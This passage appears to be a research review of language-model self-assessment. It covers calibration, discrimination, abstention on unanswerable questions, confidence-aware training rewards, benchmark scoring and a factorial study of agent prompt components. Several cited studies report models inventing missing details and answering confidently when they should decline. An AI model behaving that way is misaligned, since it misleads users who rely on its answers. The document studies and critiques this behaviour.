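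Running code provides a similar signal for programs, and Huang and colleagues list execution results among the kinds of feedback that help, along with search engines and calculators. But the signal depends on the quality of the tests. In its review of earlier work, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) names poor feedback as a known limit on code repair. When a model writes its own tests, a faulty test can reject a correct program, which can raise b again. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a method that estimates the reliability of the programs it derives tests from and discards the tests from any program that scores below 0.95. With GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, results kept improving over repeated rounds. ConTested, a rival method without this filter, stayed below the success rate of the unrevised programs.

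Advice from another model is also an outside signal, but an unreliable one. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by a Mistral model to each of 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve them again. Llama alone scored 83.8% and Mistral alone 34.6%. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but replaced 114 correct answers with wrong ones, and its score fell to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers, spoiled ten and reached 85.2%. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also received material from Mistral. The system would have broken none if it had run the tests first and left passing programs unchanged.

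The rates b and c are thus specific to a combination of model, task and feedback, which limits how far a developer can apply them to new conditions. Reitich tested this on the arithmetic problems, using rates from one sample to predict Mistral's accuracy with Llama's help on another. When the second sample had the same mix of difficulty levels, the predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When it had a single difficulty level, they were off by 7.1 points, and estimating the rates separately for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points.

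## Reasoning ability and knowing when an answer is wrong

Models that reason better often have better-calibrated confidence, but largely because their accuracy has risen towards a level of confidence that was already high. Their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which would let them revise only the wrong ones, has not improved reliably, even though checking whether an answer follows from the question is itself a reasoning task. Some have also become less willing to decline questions that have no answer.

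### Calibration, discrimination and the M-ratio

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

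Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. A second model also gets 70 right, but states 95% confidence on each right answer and 75% on each wrong one. Its ECE is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 75 = 26 points, which is poor, but discarding its answers below 80% confidence would remove every error.

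The second model is better at discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.17.

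Discrimination still depends partly on how good a model is at the task, because strong evidence for an answer also makes it easier to judge that answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, provides a way to correct for this. In this theory, d′ measures how well a model separates the options in the task, such as true statements from false ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed separation in confidence between right and wrong answers if the model's confidence were based on all the evidence behind its answers. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′.

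If training raises d′ from 1 to 2 and meta-d′ from 0.9 to 1.2, the model reasons better and its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, but its M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Its confidence now captures a smaller share of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all of that evidence, and a higher ratio means that it also draws on something else.

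In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues report M-ratios of roughly 0.62–0.92 for confidence that models state in words or numbers, and 0.85–1.05 for confidence that researchers calculate from the probabilities models assign to their output. The ranges come from different studies of different models, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Stated confidence is also crude. On a scale of 0 to 100, over 75% of responses in one study fell on three values, and a scale of 0 to 20 gave better M-ratios.

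The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. The M-ratio usually requires a fixed set of answer options, and no one has yet extended it to open-ended answers. Most studies of reasoning models therefore report ECE, AUROC or the rate of abstention.

### Questions that have no answer

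If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. A reliable model would ask for the weight or say that it is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions of this general kind, drawn from 20 datasets. Some had missing details or false premises, and others concerned unknown facts, matters of opinion or events after the model's training. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining.

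To test the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from (R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B). Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which such training concentrates on, while accuracy on answerable questions rose. Some of the mathematics questions were GSM8K problems with everything before the final question deleted. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

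The comparison controls for model size and original training. But an average over two pairs is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, and both of these learned by imitating reasoning traces from other models, so the result does not show the direct effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 series offers more direct evidence because its developers published a version of the model after each stage of training. In most question categories, abstention improved during training on example responses and then on human preferences. It declined after the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Both comparisons also depend on a small Llama model to judge whether a response counts as abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

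Longer reasoning before answering didn't reverse the decline in abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and then made it answer. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, while abstention stayed flat on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. R1 Distill followed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

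The models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning traces than in their final answers, which were still definite. In the terms used earlier, this looks like monitoring without control, though a model trained to write "Wait" frequently may express doubt whether or not anything is wrong. When the judge also read the traces, it counted more abstentions, including on answerable questions. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision, so the failure is partly a matter of propensity.

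*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested the same reasoning instructions on questions without a determinate answer and on control questions that had one. Models recognised 77.1% of the indeterminate questions when they answered directly. As the prompts assigned longer reasoning, the figure fell to 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and 62.1%. Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 12.7 points on the indeterminate questions and 1.73 on the controls, an interaction of 11 points between reasoning and type of question. The interaction is also large in relative terms, with losses of 16% and 2%. Most of the drop came with the first request to reason, so the length of the reasoning seems to matter less than being asked for it.

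A question can also have an answer that the model isn't able to find. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tests this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Researchers can make it harder without requiring more outside knowledge. Models seldom declined to answer, even as their error rates rose sharply, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did not decline even when prompted. Like most of the models discussed here, it dates from 2025 or earlier, and later models may behave differently.

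### Accuracy that catches up with confidence

Reasoning looks more helpful when measured by calibration than by abstention, partly because higher accuracy alone can reduce calibration error. A model that always states 95% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 35 points if it is right 60% of the time and 5 points if it is right 90% of the time, even though it assesses itself the same way in both cases.

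*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks. The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. Their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was low on the benchmarks where they were most accurate and high on the hard ones. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four. If a model's confidence tracked its accuracy, its ECE would be low on both easy and hard benchmarks, and the correlation would be close to zero.

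The effect of longer reasoning on calibration depended on how much it improved accuracy. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 5.5%. If confidence had not changed, ECE should have fallen by about as much as accuracy rose, so the models probably became more confident as well. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. A plausible explanation is that a model usually can't deduce a fact it never learned, but longer reasoning can make it more confident in a guess.

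Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Because every answer to these questions is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This is a real problem for users who ask such questions, but it does not show that the models got worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, since confidence in right answers may have risen just as much.

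Mei and colleagues tested whether models estimate their confidence better when they reason about it separately. They gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, which had to state its confidence in the original answer but could not change it. A neutral request raised ECE slightly on average. Asking the copy to look for flaws usually lowered it, especially on SimpleQA. With that request, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 improved, but Claude became more overconfident and gave nearly twice as many estimates between 90% and 95%.

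Where the request worked, it may only have made the models less confident in general. If a model is overconfident on every question, subtracting 15 points from all its estimates will improve its calibration without showing which answers are wrong. Comparing AUROC before and after the request would show whether the models got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the study reports only calibration errors. Claude's result does show that being asked to find flaws doesn't lower every model's confidence.

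### Whether better reasoners discriminate better

Sha and colleagues, whose results Liu and colleagues summarise, found that long reasoning traces improved models' performance but made it harder for them to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones also weakened this ability, and in some model families the smallest reasoning model was the best at it. Sha and colleagues suggest that a long chain of intermediate steps is harder to assess as a whole. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, which appears to be the same study, covers 17 models in five experiments. However, the tasks all involved manipulating digits, so the explanation might not apply to a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

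In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident than older ones and better at making this distinction, but most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

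According to Liu and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues also found that reasoning models were no better than others at these predictions. The evidence for this has to come from the study's multi-step tasks, where the models were free to reason. In the coding experiment, reasoning models had a reasoning budget of zero so that they would not solve the task before predicting the result. Predicting success in advance is also a different skill from judging a finished answer, because the model does not yet have an answer to check for mistakes.

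Zeng, Xuan and colleagues report in *Thinking Out Loud* that imitating reasoning traces and reinforcement learning can both improve the calibration of stated confidence. This need not contradict Sha and colleagues, because a model can improve at calibration while getting worse at discrimination. Their results do rule out the claim that reasoning training always damages self-assessment.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a model before and after it learned to imitate medical reasoning. Its accuracy, ECE and Brier score all improved, but its reasoning steps contained more factual errors, which checking the calibration of final answers would not have revealed. The model still hedged in the right places, since hedged steps were 23 to 25 percentage points more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones both before and after training. But the overall amount of hedging hardly changed,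 from 0.40 to 0.42, while errors became more common. A doctor reading the trace would see about as much caution as before and have no reason to suspect that the reasoning had become less reliable.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.05 and abstaining gets 0. Guessing has the higher average reward whenever there is any chance of success, so training pushes the model towards always answering. This is a plausible reason why abstention fell in the last stage of Tülu's training.

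The same reward has no direct effect on stated confidence, because a right answer gets 1 whether the model says it is certain or only 50% sure. Overconfidence must have another source, perhaps the model's existing habits or learning to write in a decisive style. Better calibration would not automatically produce abstention either, because a model that correctly estimates its chance of being right at 5% still gets the highest expected reward by guessing.

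Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the Brier penalty is subtracted from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

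For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. Under the ordinary reward, it would receive 0.60 either way.

Both parts of the reward are needed. If training rewarded only accurate confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, which is less than the expected p² for any answer with a nonzero chance p of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that other penalties also work, provided they are bounded and reward honest probabilities.

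A logarithmic penalty fails because it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, a model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, so it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting no confidence in it. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

### Results of rewarding accurate confidence

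Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
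|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for accurate confidence added | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63.0% of the time would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, almost exactly the scores in the middle row. Ordinary training still improved calibration on HotpotQA, lowering ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. The paper's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is therefore true only outside the training task.

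The new reward lowered the model's average confidence and also raised AUROC, meaning that confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and rose slightly on the other datasets. For this model, learning to reason and learning to assess its answers did not have to interfere with each other.

The experiment also has the four conditions needed to calculate an interaction, because Damani and colleagues tested models trained with each reward both with and without a prompt to analyse their uncertainty before stating it.

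| ECE | HotpotQA, no analysis | HotpotQA, with analysis | Other datasets, no analysis | Other datasets, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Reward for accurate confidence added | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, analysis cut the error by 0.03 after ordinary training and by 0.06 after the new training. On the other datasets, it cut the error by 0.07 and 0.05, respectively. The interaction is small and changes direction between the two sets of results, so the benefits of analysis and the new training roughly add up on this scale. Prompting an ordinary reasoning model to think about its uncertainty brought only a fraction of the improvement that came from rewarding it for estimating that uncertainty accurately.

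Results on mathematics were less clear-cut. The new reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, with almost no change in accuracy. A second model trained only to estimate confidence matched that ECE and achieved an AUROC of 0.78, but its estimates were less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Showing the reasoning model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but lowered its accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%.

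Calibration on unfamiliar tasks remained poor in absolute terms, with an ECE of 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. It also never learned to abstain. The new reward gives p² for an honest attempt, which is greater than zero, so the model should still answer every question. A developer who wants it to decline has to choose a confidence threshold and withhold answers below it. The improvement in AUROC makes such a threshold more useful, but the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform on questions like those Kirichenko and colleagues collected.

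### Whether benchmarks have to change

Developers choose the training reward, and they also compete on public benchmarks that usually give no credit for declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) argues that models won't abstain reliably unless those benchmarks change. On a four-choice test, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining to answer earns 0, so a developer whose model learns to abstain falls in the rankings relative to one whose model guesses.

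His remedy gives separate scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If these scores are R, W and A, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

(A − W) ÷ (R − W)

With 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the threshold is 50%. Doubling the penalty for a wrong answer raises it to 67%. Ravikumar applied both rules to published SimpleQA results:

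| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| A program that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o was right almost seven times as often as Claude 3 Sonnet but scored lower under both rules because it guessed so often. In the last row, a program with no knowledge gets the best score, which is awkward for the proposal. Ravikumar accepts this and recommends publishing results for a range of penalties, along with abstention rates and calibration. The ranking depends on how serious an error is, which differs between a hospital and a quiz app.

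Ravikumar concedes that developers have narrowed the gap without new benchmarks, by using post-training to make models better at admitting ignorance. He doubts that post-training helps when a model is confident in a wrong answer. He calls scoring reform "necessary, not sufficient" but says he would withdraw the stronger claim if post-training alone brought the error rate below 10% on an abstention benchmark that separates out questions no system could answer with the information and tools provided.

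Nobody has reported that result, but the case for necessity is weak even without it. One argument relies on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024), which proves that a system that always answers, and answers consistently however a question is worded, must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem. Ravikumar does not claim that current language models are as consistent as the theorem assumes. The other argument is about incentives, which can discourage something without making it impossible. Damani and colleagues got much better confidence estimates by changing the training reward, and they did not need any leaderboard to change first.

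The incentive argument is stronger for abstention than for stated confidence. On a test that scores only accuracy, attaching an honest 30% confidence to an answer does not lower the score, whereas withholding the answer gives up a 30% chance of a point. Companies that care about rankings may therefore readily adopt calibrated confidence and still ship models that answer everything. Scoring reform would probably help, and some has already happened. Ravikumar describes a 2025 index that penalises wrong answers and gives abstentions a neutral score. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it.

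### Whether self-reports draw on internal states

A model could state well-calibrated confidence without access to its own workings, for instance by learning that questions about obscure dates are usually hard. The fresh copies that judged reasoning traces for Mei and colleagues were in much the same position as an outside reader. Concept-injection experiments test for something closer to introspection. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic developed the method in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Researchers add a pattern of activity associated with a concept to a model's neural network while it is running, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. Because the prompt doesn't reveal the concept, a correct report has to depend in some way on the altered internal state.

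Models can sometimes detect an injected concept. VentureBeat gives a success rate of 20% for Claude, under difficult conditions and without training for the task. Very strong injections made the concept take over the model's output, and some variants of the model often reported injections that had not happened. Models probably made up many of the details they added to correct reports. Some successes may also not reflect detection, because injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it even if it has detected nothing.

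These results show that self-reports can depend on internal states, but not that ordinary statements of confidence do. Models may still contain information about their errors that such statements could use. In the medical study, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity predicted faulty reasoning steps with an AUROC of about 0.82, although the steps' position and surface features explained part of this performance. Liu and colleagues describe other work in which models had information that predicted their success on a task but often failed to adjust their behaviour accordingly.

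## A factorial experiment on five agent components

When a model has information about its errors but does not act on it, an engineer can try to supply the missing step through the agent scaffold, which can tell the model to plan, keep notes or evaluate its progress. Developers often add several such instructions together. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu ran every combination of five components to test whether adding more improves an agent. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agent had only one of the five. The experiment also includes the four conditions needed to calculate whether instructions to reason and to reflect each make the other more effective.

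### The agent and its components

Each component is a short block of text in the system prompt:

| Component | What the text tells the agent on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Tool use | How to search, look up a keyword and submit a final answer |
| Planning | Before acting, work out what information is missing and how best to find it |
| Memory | Keep track of confirmed facts, past searches and missing information |
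| Structured reasoning | At each step, set out the evidence, the gaps, a chain of reasoning and the next step |
| Reflection | After each observation, ask whether it helped, whether to search differently and whether to submit |

Liu tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from GSM8K under each of the 32 combinations. The agent had four steps per question and at most 256 tokens per step. Liu scored GSM8K answers as right or wrong and HotpotQA answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

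Liu then repeated 16 of the combinations on HotpotQA with ten random seeds to average out chance differences between runs. Liu also tested all 32 combinations once on HotpotQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and a selection of them with two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Tools alone against all five

Across ten seeds on HotpotQA, the agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177, which is 24% lower. The paper reports 32% because it divides the difference by the lower score. The tools-only agent scored higher in eight of the ten seeds (p = 0.023). Excluding the seed that first suggested the comparison raises p to 0.046.

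The full agent may do worse than the tools-only agent just because each added component does a little harm of its own. That would fit Liu's term for such losses, cross-component interference, but not Liu's description of the components as undermining each other, because it involves no negative interaction. Added singly to the tools, memory lowered F1 by 0.006, planning by 0.011, structured reasoning by 0.018 and reflection by 0.040, though only reflection's loss was statistically reliable (p = 0.008). If those losses simply add up, the full agent should score 0.158. It scored 0.019 higher, a gap well within the error of a prediction built from several noisy averages.

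On GSM8K, the tools-only agent solved 22% of problems. Adding reflection raised this to 33%, and adding structured reasoning as well raised it to 43%, the best result. The agent with all five components solved 24%. Reflection seems to have helped with arithmetic but hurt searching, though the GSM8K results come from a single run of 100 problems.

The paper's main claim is that some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set in every setting. This is weak evidence against large scaffolds, because the paper compares the full set with as many as 31 smaller ones. If all 32 combinations were equally good, one of the smaller sets would still score highest by chance 31 times out of 32.

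Prompt wording also affects the results. Liu rewrote the instructions in three equivalent ways, and the tools-only agent beat the full one each time, by 3%, 20% and 13%. But the ranking of the six combinations tested changed considerably between versions, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.49. Some of the harm attributed to a component may therefore come from how its instructions were phrased.

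### Reasoning and reflection with tools present

These are the HotpotQA scores for the two-by-two test, with tools available in all four conditions. The bottom row is calculated from Liu's published scores.

| | Llama 8B, first run | Llama 8B, ten seeds | Llama 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools + structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Tools + reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
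| Tools + both | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| Interaction | +0.126 | +0.045 | −0.022 |

In the first run, the interaction is 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126. This is a large positive interaction, yet the agent with both instructions scored 0.271, slightly below the 0.284 of the agent with neither. The reasoning instruction alone lowered the score by 0.067 and the reflection instruction alone by 0.072, so the additive baseline for the pair is 0.145. The pair scored well above that baseline because together the instructions lowered the score by only 0.013. When each component lowers the score on its own, the additive baseline is below the starting score, so an engineer who saw only that the interaction was positive might add both instructions and end up with a slightly worse agent.

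The ten-seed interaction is +0.045, about a third as large as the first run's. In the first run, the tools-only agent and the agent with both instructions each scored 0.051 above their ten-seed averages, which raised that run's interaction. If the four averages vary independently, the standard error of the ten-seed interaction is about 0.022, so the result is borderline.

The pattern may arise because the two instructions overlap. With structured reasoning, the agent has to list gaps and name the next step, and with reflection, it has to consider whether to search differently. An agent already using part of its 256 tokens for the first task may lose little by adding the second. Liu has not confirmed a mechanism for any of the losses. Three attempts to find one, using the model's internal activity, the entropy of its output and a map of how information flows between components, failed.

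Liu argues that prompt length is not the cause, because agents with real components scored six to nine times higher than agents with meaningless padding of the same length. But the padded agents scored only 0.031 and 0.024, as low as agents without tools, so the padding had probably replaced the tool instructions too. A better control would keep the tools and add padding. Conflict between instructions is another possible cause. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* suggests that the database agent described earlier ignored its stored facts because its plan was an explicit command.

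Without tools, the same calculation for reasoning and reflection in the first run gives 0.054 − 0.099 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.048. The difference between the two results, about +0.175, is the three-way interaction, which measures how much the reasoning-by-reflection interaction depends on having tools. Liu calls this result exploratory, and its confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352. The abstract attributes it to "Tool Use, Self-Reflection, and Retrieval", but retrieval is not one of the five components. The value matches the interaction among tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which the paper abbreviates as T, SR and R, so the abstract's wording probably comes from expanding SR and R incorrectly.

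### Shapley values

With scores for all 32 combinations, Liu could also use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for the full agent's score among its components. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across every possible order of adding the components.

In the first run, the agent scored 0.047 with no components, 0.284 with only tools, 0.099 with only structured reasoning and 0.217 with both. Tools add 0.237 if they come first and 0.118 if they come second, so their Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.178. Reasoning adds 0.052 if it comes first and subtracts 0.067 if it comes second, so its value is −0.008. The two values sum to 0.170, the pair's total gain over the bare agent. With all five components, the same method averages over 120 possible orders.

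| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tools account for 70% of the total absolute value on HotpotQA. Much of this may have little to do with searching, because the tool instructions also contain the command for submitting a final answer. As Liu acknowledges, an agent without them may know the answer but have no proper way to submit it. The GSM8K values sum to 0.24, the same as the full agent's accuracy, so the bare agent solved almost no problems. Elenjical and colleagues measured 80.7% on the same benchmark for the older Llama-3-8B without their structured prompt. Even Liu's best combination, at 43%, is far below what a model of this size can do, so the experiment seems to measure how the components affect an agent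 whose format already limits its performance.

A Shapley value is also an average over contexts, so it can hide large differences between them. Reflection's value of +0.004 on HotpotQA could mean that it never has an effect, or that it helps in half of the contexts and hurts in the other half.

### The test for diminishing returns

Components have diminishing returns if each one adds no more to a set of components than to any subset of that set. This property, called submodularity, would make agents easier to design. A component that failed to help a simple agent could not help a more complex agent built on it, so an engineer could rule that component out early.

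Liu checked all 325 comparisons possible among the 32 combinations. In 183 of them, or 56% (confidence interval 43% to 66%), the component added more to the larger set than to the smaller one. If the components' effects were perfectly additive, noise would produce a rate of about 50%, which is within the interval, so the result is not evidence against additivity.

Liu accepts this and relies instead on the ratio of the two gains. The median ratio was 0.52, whereas diminishing returns would require at least 1. However, noise biases this measure as well. When noise gives the two gains opposite signs, their ratio is negative and therefore below 1. When the signs agree, the ratio should be below 1 about half the time. Additive components with small effects would therefore also have a median ratio below 1.

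Liu's more interesting evidence is that the effect changes sign in 18 of the 20 largest violations. For instance, adding structured reasoning to the tools-only agent lowered its score by 0.067, but adding it to an agent with tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. None of the 20 is significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and with 325 noisy comparisons, many of the most extreme will look dramatic by chance.

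On GSM8K, adding reflection to the tools-only agent raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning produced the best score in the experiment. These results contradict the paper's claim that building an agent one component at a time fails on this benchmark because adding any one component to the tools lowers accuracy.

### An additive model and components that change sign

Liu also fitted the 32 HotpotQA scores with an additive model, in which each component changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. This model explained 91.6% of the variance. Adding an interaction for each pair of components raised this to 93.7%, but the larger model predicted combinations left out of the fit less well (74.8% against 87.2%). Liu concludes that engineers can assess components independently. Elsewhere, Liu argues that no general ranking of components can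 be reliable because their effects change sign.

Both conclusions come from the same 32 numbers, and splitting up the variance resolves most of the conflict between them. Whether the agent has tools explains 86% of the variance, and the fixed effects of the other four components add less than 6 percentage points. The additive model's high overall fit therefore mainly reflects that agents with tools outperform agents without them. Among the 16 combinations with tools, which are the ones an engineer would choose between, an additive model explains only about 37% of the variance.

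The other 63% could be interaction or noise, and a single run cannot separate the two. The standard deviation across the 16 scores is 0.040, while the standard deviation between seeds for a single combination is 0.027 to 0.049. The pairwise model's failure therefore shows only that 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten interactions, and the interactions may still exist.

The ten-seed averages provide a partial check. This table, also calculated from Liu's published scores, gives the change in F1 from adding reflection to each agent that has tools:

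| Already present, besides tools | 8B, first run | 8B, ten seeds | 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.072 | −0.040 | +0.072 |
| Memory | +0.024 | −0.034 | +0.019 |
| Planning | −0.044 | | +0.005 |
| Planning, memory | −0.036 | | +0.036 |
| Reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 | +0.050 |
| Reasoning, memory | +0.030 | | +0.005 |
| Reasoning, planning | +0.107 | −0.011 | +0.054 |
| Reasoning, planning, memory | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.057 |

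Most of the apparent changes in the sign of reflection's effect were probably noise. In the first run, reflection seemed to greatly harm some agents and greatly help others. Three of the gains have ten-seed averages, in which two of the gains, including the largest, became losses and the third shrank to 0.005.

There is still a milder interaction between reflection and structured reasoning. Reflection lowered the 8B agent's score by 0.034 to 0.040 without structured reasoning, but hardly at all with it. Someone who tested reflection only on the tools-only agent would therefore overestimate how much it harms agents that also use structured reasoning.

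Estimating interactions properly takes far more data. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tested 8,192 prompts for the sum "3+2=" on two small open models. The prompts combined an optional instruction with any selection from ten worked examples, half of them wrong. They scored each prompt by the probability of the answer "5" relative to its probability with no additions. The fixed effects in an additive model explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Liu mistakenly cites these figures as the fit of a model with pairwise interactions. Adding interactions among the examples raised the fit to about 85% for Mistral and 80% for GPT-OSS.

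Lauziere and colleagues also found that pairs of wrong examples usually did less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Reasoning and reflection follow a similar pattern in Liu's agent, where adding the second harmful component does less harm than adding the first. But a probability cannot fall below zero, which may partly explain this result.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which studies systems that look up documents before answering, also found effects that were roughly additive on average but not in every combination. The interaction between two stages of the system was small overall, but half of the 20 combinations differed from the additive prediction by at least 0.02 on a measure of faithfulness to the sources. Splitting a question into parts did better than predicted with two methods of checking the retrieved material and worse than predicted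 with no check. The paper labels these patterns exploratory.

### Larger models

Reflection lowered the tools-only agent's score on the 8B model and raised it on the 70B model. Liu treats this as a reversal, but the 70B result comes from one run of a model compressed to 4-bit precision. Averaged over the eight agents in the table, reflection's effect is +0.008 in the 8B model's first run and +0.023 in the 70B model's, so the models differ much less on average than they do for the tools-only agent. The best score on the 70B model was 0.441, compared with 0.372 for the agent with all five components, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

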